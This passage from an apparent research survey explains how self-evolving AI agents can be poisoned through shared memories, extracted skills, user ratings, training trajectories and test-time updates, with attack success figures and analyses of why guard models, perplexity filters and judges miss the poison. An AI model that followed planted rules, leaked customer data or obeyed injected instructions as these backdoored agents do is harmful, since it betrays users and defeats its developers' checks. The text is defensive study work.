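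In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) exploit this weakness with an attack called Obsessive Experience Poisoning. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that reflects on its conversations and keeps the resulting rules in a shared memory. He submits an unusual problem with a correct solution that would fail on most ordinary problems, and describes a disaster that would follow if the agent didn't use it. In the shop example, he might add to the jug conversation that a courier could be badly cut and the shop sued. This is plausible for broken glass and gives the agent a strong reason to treat the exception as a safety rule.

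Wang, Lou and colleagues report that, with an agent running on GPT-4o, their attack succeeded on 59.14% of school maths problems, 52.00% of medical exam questions and 71.93% of tool-use tasks. The agent's accuracy fell from about 91% to 40% in maths and from 87% to 43% in medicine. In tool use, where the attack was meant to waste money, the average number of steps per task rose from 1.18 to 2.87. They also added a self-written skill module to OpenClaw, the personal agent described earlier, and ran it on GPT-5.4. Under attack, its maths accuracy fell from 98.86% to 28.57%.

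The attack's success depended mostly on the threatened disaster. With only the problem and its solution, the attack succeeded in 14.57% of maths trials. The attack was also hard to filter because each case was correct. A language model that screened inputs and memories for harm, errors and bad logic reduced the attack's success rate in maths to 40.29%, while it reduced the rates of four older attacks to below 15%.

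However, the attack had little effect when the attacker's cases made up a small share of the batch the agent reflected on, and it worked best when they made up the whole batch. The attacker's method did not apply to the other cases, so they gave the agent evidence that the method had limits.

*SkillPoison* relies even more on true records. Its attacker can't change what the agent did, what resulted or whether the result passed verification, but he chooses which successful trajectories are used for extraction and attaches notes on why they succeeded. The chosen trajectories all contain the behaviour he wants to spread, in varied tasks where it happens to be right.

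In one test, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains the second word for word. This works for "The customer complained and the manager apologised" and "the manager apologised". It fails for "the customer beside the manager complained", which contains "the manager complained" but doesn't imply it. An agent that has seen only pairs where the shortcut works could well write it down as a skill.

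With 15 chosen experiences and DeepSeek-v4-flash, this test gave attack success rates of 73.68% on AutoSkill and 71.05% on Trace2Skill. The rates were 17.86% and 95.71% respectively in a test on recognising paraphrases, and 30.56% and 36.64% in a test on writing data-analysis code. A case counted as a success only if the agent solved it without the attack, failed it with the attack, and showed signs of the planted behaviour. But the tests deliberately included cases that could expose misuse of the shortcut, and all the sentence pairs were cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A rate of 73.68% therefore does not mean that an agent in ordinary use would fail about three-quarters of its work.

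The results also depended heavily on the model. In the paraphrase test, replacing DeepSeek-v4-flash with GPT-5.5 lowered success from 95.71% to 17.24% on Trace2Skill but raised it from 17.86% to 52.30% on AutoSkill.

As in OEP, the attacker's commentary mattered a great deal. Part of each note explained how the result would have differed without the chosen behaviour. Removing that explanation reduced success on the sentence test from 73.68% to 1.03% on AutoSkill, and from 71.05% to 34.02% on Trace2Skill. The experiences are genuine, but the attack also includes a note that steers the lesson. Where the system allows it, a defender can remove that advantage by giving the evolver the task record without anyone's explanation of why the task went well. This is harder in the shop's case, because a customer can put the explanation in the conversation itself.

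### Repetition makes a behaviour look like experience

A single odd event may be an accident, so an evolver can reasonably ignore it. PoisonedEvolution, the attack by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, therefore contributes several records that agree. Each describes an obstacle, the planted behaviour and then success. If the system learns from failures, the records instead show tasks failing because the agent did not do what the attacker wants. For example, records about refunds might show customers giving up in anger because the agent insisted on a return.

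The attacker can read the skill he wants to change and add records to the pool, but he can't see the other records or the evolver's instructions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested four behaviours: sending out sensitive data, deleting source files, fetching software from the wrong place and switching off safety checks. They used harmless stand-ins and ran none of the actions. Most tests used a skill for editing spreadsheets, with three attacker records in a batch of 30.

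On SkillClaw, the planted behaviour appeared in the finished skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). Results ranged from 70 of 100 trials with GPT-5.4 to all 100 with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and a large Qwen3.5 model. The researchers had turned off SkillClaw's optional checks on session quality and on new skills before publication. Those checks do not establish who supplied a record, but they might have stopped some of the attacks.

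| Attacker's records | Total records in the batch | Trials with the behaviour in the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

Adding a second record made far more difference than diluting three records among 97 clean ones. OEP, by contrast, did poorly as a small share of a batch. The clean records may explain the difference, since OEP's showed tasks where the attacker's method did not apply, whereas an ordinary spreadsheet session is unlikely to contain anything about where to fetch software. As with stored memories, clean records may help little unless they cover the same subject as the attacker's.

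When the researchers placed the behaviour at one point in otherwise clean records, it reached the skill in 8 of 25 trials. Splitting it across records raised this to 11. It reached the skill in all 25 only when they also tied it convincingly to the task's success.

Trace2Skill was harder to poison than SkillClaw, with attacks succeeding in 369 of 600 trials. Switching off safety checks was the easiest behaviour to plant in SkillClaw (146 of 150 trials) and the hardest in Trace2Skill (28 of 150). The Trace2Skill attack used failed tasks, and missing software or leftover files can plausibly explain a failure, while a safety check usually can't. A defender therefore can't assume that the most alarming behaviour is the hardest to plant, because an evolver accepts whatever seems to answer the question it was given.

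The poisoned skill also remained useful. On 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill fully solved 20, compared with 18 for an agent with no skill. The gain is tiny, but a team that checked only whether the skill made the agent worse would have no reason to reject it.

### Planting a backdoor with ordinary requests

A skill can also hold a backdoor, which is harder to plant because the evolver must learn both what to do and when not to do it. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) shows that an attacker can plant one just by sending requests to the agent, without seeing the skill or choosing which trajectories the evolver reads.

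Each of the attacker's requests combines a real task with examples from another task, marked as accepted or rejected. The examples show that an extra action is right only when the trigger is present. The attacker also asks the agent to work out this rule and state it before starting. The agent then completes the task, performs the extra action, and leaves a trajectory that includes its own explanation of the backdoor. The attacker repeats this over different tasks so that the rule looks generally useful. Ordinary tasks without the trigger still show the agent behaving normally.

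The researchers ran the attack on question answering, document research and spreadsheets, using stand-ins such as an extra line after an answer. Each evolver read 40 trajectories, half of them with the trigger. The researchers then gave the agent new tasks that did not mention the rule. With a Qwen3-VL model, the backdoor worked in 45.6% of triggered tasks on SkillOpt and 51.1% on Trace2Skill. It worked in 51.7% when they wrote the same rule directly into a skill file, so the attack worked almost as well without access to the file.

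Those rates understate how reliably the agent followed the rule. A case counts only if the agent also completes the original task correctly, and on SkillOpt it did so for 50.0% of the triggered tasks. So it also performed the planted action in about nine out of ten of the tasks it completed correctly. In the shop example, the refund agent would handle a complaint properly and also send money to the attacker.

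The backdoor was fairly durable. On SkillOpt, five triggered trajectories among 40 were enough for a 39.4% success rate. After one to five further rounds of learning from clean trajectories, the rate was between 42.2% and 46.7%. The clean tasks did not contradict the backdoor rule because it applied only when the trigger was present.

Luo and colleagues also found success rates of about 70% with GPT-5.5 and suggest that stronger models amplify the attack. Much of that increase probably comes from how they measured success, since GPT-5.5 completed more of the original tasks. Wang, Lou and colleagues make a similar claim, and their attack worked about twice as often on GPT-4o as on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5.4 was the most resistant of the six models in the SkillClaw tests. Defenders should not expect a stronger model to solve the problem, though the evidence that it makes the attack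 more effective is mixed.

### Written, loaded and acted on

A harmful skill has to pass the same three stages as a planted memory: the evolver writes it, the agent loads it, and the agent acts on it. The five studies differ in how many of these stages they cover.

| Attack | What the study counts as success | How far this goes |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEvolution, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues | New text describing the planted behaviour appears in the skill | Written |
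| SkillJack, by Ying and colleagues | The system selects a skill that a detector recognises as harmful | Selected for loading |
| The query-only backdoor, by Luo and colleagues | The agent completes a triggered task and performs the extra action | Acted on |
| *SkillPoison* | A task that used to succeed now fails, with signs of the planted behaviour | Acted on, with a wrong result |
| OEP, by Wang, Lou and colleagues | The learned rule causes later tasks to go wrong or waste steps | Acted on, with a wrong or costly result |

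PoisonedEvolution's 91.0% is thus a rate of poisoned files, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues say they do not claim compromise at run time. They warn against merging the stages into one attack success rate, because blocking the final action leaves the skill poisoned, and a poisoned skill that no test has triggered can still do harm later.

SkillJack's figures also need care, because a real attacker would rarely manage to poison most of a skill library. SkillX selected a harmful skill in 56.2% of 32 tasks designed to attract one, but 305 of the 356 skills in its library came from poisoned trajectories. With Anything2Skill the rate was 89.2%, and every skill in the library came from a poisoned trajectory. In ordinary tasks, SkillX selected a harmful skill in 3 of 15.

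SkillJack's results are also hard to combine because Ying and colleagues measured evasion by whether their detectors missed a skill, but success by whether the same kinds of detector recognised the selected skill as harmful. The successes therefore come largely from skills that a detector could catch, so multiplying the share that escaped the judge by the share selected would not give the chance of an undetected attack. They also checked the code that a model wrote with the skills loaded and found dangerous calls in three of four poisoned tasks, but they did not run anything against a live service.

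An agent can load a skill and be influenced by it on nearly every task, yet rarely cause the harm the skill's author wanted. *SkillPoison* includes a version of OEP adapted to the paraphrase test. On Trace2Skill, which loads its skill every time, the skill influenced the agent in 98.09% of cases but produced the planted failure in only 6.21%.

The studies also disagree about how easily an agent can be made to write a harmful skill. In a small trial, *SkillPoison* tested nine instances each of SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution on two systems. SkillJack produced the complete behaviour in three of nine attempts on Trace2Skill and none on AutoSkill. PoisonedEvolution failed in all 18, although its own developers had succeeded in 61.5% of their Trace2Skill trials. Both attacks did far better in the main experiment, where the planted behaviour was a harmless-looking shortcut, and PoisonedEvolution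 reached 93.55% on paraphrases with Trace2Skill. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival attack, who had to adapt these two to their own tests. But the higher success with harmless-looking behaviour fits the refund case, where the rule an attacker wants looks like ordinary good service.

Almost all of these tests planted a skill once and then measured it. In a working agent, the skill would go on to produce new trajectories. If the shop's agent refunds a hundred damaged toasters without asking for them back, the evolver's next update will draw on records of a hundred satisfied customers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues point out that such records could look like independent support for the rule, though they did not measure the effect. By then the attacker's own conversations would be a small part of the evidence, and deleting them would leave plenty from which the evolver could write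 the rule again.

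## Planting knowledge through weight updates from feedback and use

The shop's manager can open a skill file and read the refund rule in it. If the developer instead trains the agent's model on its interactions with those hundred satisfied customers, the rule is stored in the model's weights, where the manager can't read it.

Developers can train an agent on users' ratings of its replies, on trajectories of its finished tasks or, in some research systems, on each message as it arrives. An attacker who can only send messages and rate the replies has the least control, because the agent writes the text being rated. The attacker can still get a false statement into the weights if they can make the agent produce it some of the time.

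### How an upvote changes a model

Training on ratings starts with two identical copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other changes. For a prompt x and a reply y, this quantity measures how much more likely the reply has become:

r_θ(x, y) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here θ stands for the weights alone. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the changing copy gives reply y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the frozen copy does. Before training, r is 0 for every reply, and a reply's r rises as training makes that reply more likely.

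KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single replies that users have marked with a thumb up or down. It adjusts θ to reduce this loss:

L_KTO(θ) = E[ 1 − σ( f β ( r_θ(x, y) − z₀(x) ) ) ]

- E is the average over all the rated replies.
- f is the rating, +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
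- β is a positive constant that sets how strongly a change in r affects the loss.
- z₀(x) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) measures how far the changing copy's replies to x have moved from the reference overall. Subtracting it means that a reply has to gain more than this general drift to count as strengthened.

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs. A user sees two replies to the same prompt and prefers one, y_w, to the other, y_l:

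L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ) ]

In both methods, the loss falls when the reply that users liked becomes more likely. Neither formula has a term for whether the reply is true or who rated it. If the shop's agent once tells a customer to keep a dented toaster and she upvotes the answer, training makes that answer more likely.

An agent that has learned the real policy will rarely state the false one, so the attacker has little to upvote. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker gets around this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the model's own output when it gives the false one.

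The random choice works best when the true and false replies are equally likely. Suppose the model has only these two replies and gives the false one with probability p. An upvote on the false reply shifts the balance between them by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because there is little left to gain when the reply is already near certain. But the attacker can cast that upvote only in a fraction p of his attempts, so his average effect per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so an attempt at even odds is about 25 times as effective as one at 1%.

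Models follow such a request fairly well. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials and Qwen2.5-7B in about 47%. Zephyr-7B, which followed the request less closely, included it in 68% of its replies.

### What ratings can plant

Hillel and colleagues ran their main tests on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 2,000 rated items. They poisoned 10% of these and took the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. To measure the maximum effect of this training, they first gave the attacker direct access to the data, so that he could write the replies himself. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, only fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who watched only general scores would have seen nothing wrong.

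An attacker with an ordinary account did less well.

| What the attacker planted | False option chosen before | False option chosen after | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, using the random choice alone | 5% | 51% | Model went back to its earlier answers |
| An invented animal, with the real question added to the request | 5% | 65% | Model went back to its earlier answers |
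| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Model went back to its earlier answers |
| An insecure way of writing code | Not given | 53% | 60% of solutions insecure |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so at 51% the model was more or less guessing. Adding the real question helped, probably because training then linked the false reply to that question as well as to the odd request around it.

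The last column matters more for a shop because customers ask the agent open questions instead of giving it two policies to choose from. On open questions, the invented animal and the false news did not appear even when 2,000 of 5,000 items were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 items poisoned, false answers reached 16%, but few attackers could supply half of a product's feedback.

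Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that overwriting what a model knows is harder than making it prefer something it can already do. The refund rule looks more like the code than the animal, because any customer-service model can already grant a refund without a return. Shao and colleagues also found that agents lean towards unrequested refunds once good ratings follow them. But Hillel and colleagues didn't test a business policy, so this is a guess from one successful case.

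The results also depend on the training method. With the same data, DPO gave only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open questions, while KTO gave 51% and 65%. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to KTO's, which is hard to accept given these figures. DPO does show some effect, but a developer who trains on preference pairs may be a good deal safer than one who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

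The researchers also simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from a live product, and they didn't filter it. Each of the attacker's requests spells out the false reply in advance, which a filter could have looked for.

### Poisoned trajectories

A rating affects what an agent says, while a trajectory also contains what it did. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent complete many tasks and then train a cheaper "student" to copy its actions. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, identify three points where an attacker can compromise this process:

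- **The data.** The attacker supplies trajectories in which a trigger appears and the agent responds with a harmful action.
- **The base model.** He publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer trains it further on clean data.
- **The environment.** He puts a prompt injection in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher obeys it while collecting trajectories, and the student learns from the result. The attacker never touches the dataset.

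One of their two test settings, τ-Bench, is close to the shop. It simulates customer service, including a retail store where the agent looks up and changes orders. The researchers collected 4,000 samples from successful tasks and added poisoned ones in which the agent encountered the trigger in a tool's output, sent the customer's details to an outside server, and then finished the task.

With 40 poisoned samples, the trained agent never sent the data. It did so in 1.02% of tasks with 80 poisoned samples and in 97.13% with 100, which was 2.5% of the training data. A small increase in poisoning can make a backdoor almost fully reliable, so a defender who finds no effect at one level can't assume that slightly more would be harmless.

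The poisoning did not show in the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. Poisoned models completed about as many tasks as models trained on clean data, and many more than untrained ones. In the environment attack, for example, Qwen2.5-7B completed 22.61% of retail tasks before training and 43.77% after it. A developer would see a large improvement and have good reason to release the model.

That attack poisoned 200 retail samples and made the student leak data in every test. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the researchers poisoned 1,242 of 54,000 samples, and the student leaked data in 91.65% of tasks. Those samples had passed two checks by language models. One labelled each trajectory with a goal, and the other kept only the trajectories that made sense.

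The trigger in the environment attack was the prompt injection itself, but training on trajectories where the teacher had obeyed the injected text made the student far more likely to obey it. Without this poisoned training, the same injection worked in only 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks. An agent that trains on its own trajectories would be both teacher and student, so one successful injection could make the next more likely to succeed. Boisvert and colleagues trained each student once, so they did not measure such a loop.

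### Why guard models passed the data

The researchers ran four guard models over the training data. The table gives the share of poisoned samples each flagged, with the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged in brackets.

| Guard model | Supplied data, retail | Supplied data, web | Poisoned environment, retail | Poisoned environment, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% (0.9%) | 0.11% (0.06%) | 0.0% (0.9%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
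| AprielGuard | 4.3% (6.3%) | 3.19% (0.62%) | 9.7% (6.5%) | 69.3% (0.0%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% (0.2%) | 0.99% (0.80%) | 0.0% (0.4%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% (51.8%) | 7.46% (9.32%) | 20.8% (50.3%) | 6.6% (6.0%) |

In most cases the guards flagged poisoned samples about as often as clean ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean retail data because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card numbers. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the guards' failure to judging inputs and outputs in isolation. Sending a customer's details to another system is routine when a courier needs an address but theft when nobody asked for it, so a guard needs information about the task to distinguish the two.

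AprielGuard did well, catching 69.3% of the poisoned samples with no false alarms. The samples it caught contained an openly written injection, which is the kind of text a guard can recognise. It would still have left about 380 poisoned samples in the web data. In the direct attack on web data, 225 samples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%, so the remaining samples might well have been enough for the attack to work. Nobody tested this by training a model on the filtered data.

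### What later clean training did

Further training on clean trajectories may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained poisoned models further on up to 5,000 clean samples of tool use, and the backdoor still worked in over 90% of tests on τ-Bench's airline customer-service tasks. For the web tasks, they used a clean version of the poisoned dataset, and the backdoor worked in every test.

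These models were initially trained on very heavily poisoned data, with 50% of the tool-use data and 25% of the web data poisoned. A backdoor planted with 100 samples might fade sooner.

A further test began with 5% poisoning and used reinforcement learning, which is closer to how Cursor updates Composer. The model practised on 200 clean retail tasks and earned a reward for each one it completed. After three passes, its task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor's success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. Training did not penalise the backdoor, because the trigger never appeared and an agent that leaked data while completing a task would still have earned the full reward.

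Using a larger model did not protect against the attack. At 5% poisoning, it worked in 47.04% of tests on a 3-billion-parameter model and in over 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

How well the attack fitted the task did make a difference. A trigger that read like ordinary page text worked in 98.2% of tests, compared with 8.4% for a meaningless string of the same length. When the planted action was to leave for another website, the attack worked in 69% of tests, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer would notice. Issuing a refund, by contrast, fits a support agent's job very closely.

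### Updates in the middle of a conversation

Some research systems use test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the current request just before the model answers. The aim is usually to improve performance on unfamiliar material, and the systems usually restore the original weights afterwards.

Even brief training at test time can weaken a model's refusals. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) gave several open models harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of ten answers complied. Training an adapter on the plain request raised the average success rate from 4% to 17%, although the rate barely changed for the two largest models. When the attacker could also supply a few examples of compliant openings for training, the average reached 95%.

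*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied a version where the changes accumulate. The service answers each message, trains a small adapter on that message, and keeps the adapter for the rest of the conversation. An attacker sends a series of messages that starts harmlessly and moves step by step towards a harmful request.

A gradual approach like this can also work on a chatbot whose weights stay fixed, so the researchers ran each of 100 message sequences twice, once with updates on and once with them off. They counted how often the model complied with the final request, which was never used for training.

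| Model | One answer, updates off | One answer, updates on | Any of ten answers, updates off | Any of ten answers, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

The average rise was 13 percentage points for a single answer with greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next word. With ten tries, it was 22.25 points.

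To check whether the content of the updates caused the increase, Feng and colleagues kept the conversation the same but trained the adapter on harmless text on the same topic, harmful text on a different topic, or unrelated instructions. Most of the increase disappeared in each case. The learned change was also narrow. With the earlier conversation removed, Qwen3-8B's adapter raised compliance with the request from its own session from 1% to 8%, but to only 2.1% for the other 99 requests.

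This narrowness helps explain why a detector proposed by Antonelli and colleagues failed. It checks whether an update has lowered the model's perplexity on a fixed set of harmful answers, meaning that the update has made them more probable. On Qwen3-8B it flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which succeeded. An adapter that has shifted towards one harmful request doesn't produce a consistent change across a hundred different ones. When Feng and colleagues applied the detector after every message instead, it flagged 80% of attacks and 81% of harmless conversations. Antonelli and colleagues had expected the detector to fail against attackers who adapted to it, but this attack was not designed to evade it.

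Screening the messages worked far better. Qwen3Guard flagged all 100 sequences before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh message. The attack depends on training the model on increasingly harmful text, which a guard model can recognise. The updates did not consistently help two other attacks that kept their messages innocent.

That helps a service worried about dangerous requests but does little for the shop, because a guard model would label nothing unsafe in a series of messages about damaged kettles.

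The service in this study also discards the adapter when the session ends, so the attacker changes only the model that serves him. To plant something in the model other customers use, he would need a service that kept the adapter and shared it. The experiment shows that ordinary messages can steer weights, but not that the effect would last.

### Why more clean data may not dilute the poison

Developers often assume that everyone else's contributions will dilute one attacker's. For example, 250 planted conversations make up 2.5% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.025% of a dataset of a million, which makes the larger dataset seem much safer.

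In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether planting a backdoor in a larger model takes more poisoned documents. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones saw over 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

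The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that most resembles learning from use. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset. Other studies have reported similar results. In Hillel and colleagues' tests, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false news 73% of the time. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 100 poisoned examples to make models reproduce their training data, and the share reproduced almost word for word stayed at roughly 6% to 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

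A plausible explanation is that every poisoned example moves the weights in the same direction, while clean examples about other things move them in unrelated directions, so they don't cancel the effect. Souly and colleagues add that a model may need a certain number of training steps on the poison. When they put more poisoned examples in each step, the attack needed more of them in total.

The pattern has exceptions. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the backdoor first appeared at around 80 poisoned samples in the retail data and 225 in the web data, which was about ten times larger. The number grew much more slowly than the dataset. In earlier work on human preference data, poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a backdoor that worked regardless of the request.

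There is also a theoretical objection. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof that an attacker who adds preference pairs to a dataset needs a number proportional to its size. Their own analysis concerns an attacker who reverses existing preferences in a simplified form of DPO. Each reversal shifts the training signal by a fixed amount, and the attacker needs at least

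‖g‖ / (2β)

of them. Here β is the constant from the DPO formula, and ‖g‖ is the size of the pull that the honest data would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wants.

This bound suggests how both results could hold. Honest comparisons add to the pull only if they bear on the planted behaviour. A million ratings of delivery questions would barely change ‖g‖ for the refund rule, whereas a thousand ratings of damaged-goods complaints could raise it a lot. The fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues are consistent with this. They always used as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and varied only the amount of harmless instruction data. They therefore showed that unrelated data doesn't dilute poison, but left open whether relevant data would. Stored memories and skills followed much the same rule.

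This makes the share of poisoned data a poor measure of safety. Developers who limit what one contributor can supply, for example, should cap the number of items as well as the percentage.

### What remains untested in large models

The 250-document result involved a very simple behaviour and models far smaller than those behind today's leading assistants. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents, noting that producing gibberish is very different from following a hidden policy of stealing data, and that nobody has shown that 250 documents could install such a policy in a frontier model.

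The trajectory attacks planted data theft only in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the main rating attack used a 7-billion-parameter model. Antonelli and colleagues came closest to testing a commercial system. They used a paid fine-tuning service to break the safety training of a 120-billion-parameter model for less than two dollars, but they supplied the training examples themselves, which an ordinary user of an assistant can't do.

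No published experiment tracks an attack on a product like Composer, which keeps training on new interactions. More clean training might weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor slowly degraded as clean training continued, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. But an attacker who kept their account could keep supplying new poisoned data.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

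Relevant clean data should at least help against a plain false rule. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in a series of small experiments, reported in *Homeopathic Learning*, that it can make a backdoor worse.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included a particular first name. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 similar lists. These were written without the German instruction, in response to requests that included a different name or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the original name appeared, and never when it didn't.

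The clean lists seem to have supplied a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always appear together, so training can't separate their effects, and it mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. The clean data contains the task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

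L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

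The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poisoned data. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B still needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor, even when it had 100,000 clean ones.

The effect extends beyond hidden signals in numbers. An image classifier trained on 500 mislabelled digits with a small white patch repeated the error on other patched digits 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised that to 60.5%. In a test closer to safety training, clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, while answers under a normal prompt stayed about the same.

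These experiments used small models and data the researchers built to show the effect. In most earlier work, a model trained on poison alone did learn the behaviour, and clean data only limited it to inputs containing the trigger. Both outcomes are bad for the shop. If the attacker's complaints all mention some unusual detail of the order, thousands of honest complaints without it could teach the agent to break the real policy only when that detail appears.

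They also complicate an obvious check that a developer might run on a suspicious batch of conversations, which is to train a spare copy of the model on that batch alone and see what it learns. That check would have found nothing in the 5,000 lists of numbers.

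## Screening what the agent reads and stores

A team that can't predict what its agent will learn from a batch of conversations may prefer to keep bad material out of the batch. Most teams already filter what users send to their agent, so the easiest first defence is to filter what the agent learns from as well. In the shop, that means checking customers' messages, suppliers' leaflets and stored conversations for anything like the false refund rule.

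A filter can run when text arrives, when the agent stores it, or when the agent retrieves it. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), developers of memory defences have concentrated on retrieval. A filter at retrieval can check a record together with the request it is about to influence, but it has to run for every request and usually leaves the record in the store. AM-Sentry, a defence from *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), combines stricter rules on what the agent may save with screening at retrieval.

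### What each filter checks

| Filter | What it checks | When it usually runs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | Wording, compared with known injections | When a message or document arrives | New attacks resemble the ones it learned from |
| Guard model | A message, reply or record, against categories of harm | Before the agent reads the text, or after it replies | The harm is visible in the text itself |
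| Perplexity filter | How predictable the text is to a language model | At retrieval | Attack text reads strangely |
| Model judge | The meaning of a document or record | At storage or retrieval | A capable model can recognise a false rule by reading it |
| Warning in the agent's prompt | Nothing; it tells the agent to distrust its memory | Whenever the agent acts | The agent will put the warning above the stored rule |

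The false refund rule is a poor fit for most of these assumptions. It contains no command and doesn't fall into any category of harm, unlike the openly dangerous messages that Qwen3Guard caught in Feng and colleagues' tests.

Perplexity has an exact definition. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Machine-tuned strings like the one in InjecMEM tend to score high, because hardly anyone writes that way. The refund rule is an ordinary sentence and would score low. The filter can also reject honest records. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, tested a version that compares the records retrieved together and rejects any that lie more than one scaled median absolute deviation (a measure of spread) above the median. If honest scores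 followed a bell curve, that rule would reject roughly one honest record in six.

A model judge can at least consider meaning. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the judge receives all the retrieved records and returns a cleaned version for the agent to read. But a record that is harmless on its own can still cause harm when the agent uses it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example of a record that advises an agent to deal with urgent-looking emails first, which is sensible unless the email is a phishing attempt. They cite a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory records.

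Judges have more trouble with text that the agent wrote itself. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that an agent's summary of poisoned material is a genuine summary, and without provenance its content can't be used to distinguish it from a summary of clean material. This is consistent with Ying and colleagues' finding that detection fell after extraction.

A poor filter can do more damage than the attack it is meant to stop. Wei and colleagues tested a small fine-tuned classifier as a filter on a health-record agent running on GPT-4o-mini. With the filter in place, the agent still retrieved the records planted by the AgentPoison attack every time, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 83.0% to 19.1%.

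### Six defences against one delayed attack

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Jun Wen Leong compared six defences against the document attack described earlier. In that attack, an agent reads a fake compliance memo and saves its rule to copy outgoing emails to the attacker's address.

Each run had four sessions. In the first, the agent read the memo and saved the rule. It did unrelated work in the next two, and in the last it was asked to review its stored policies and draft a project update. Leong wiped the conversation between sessions but kept the memory and the document store. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the attacker an email.

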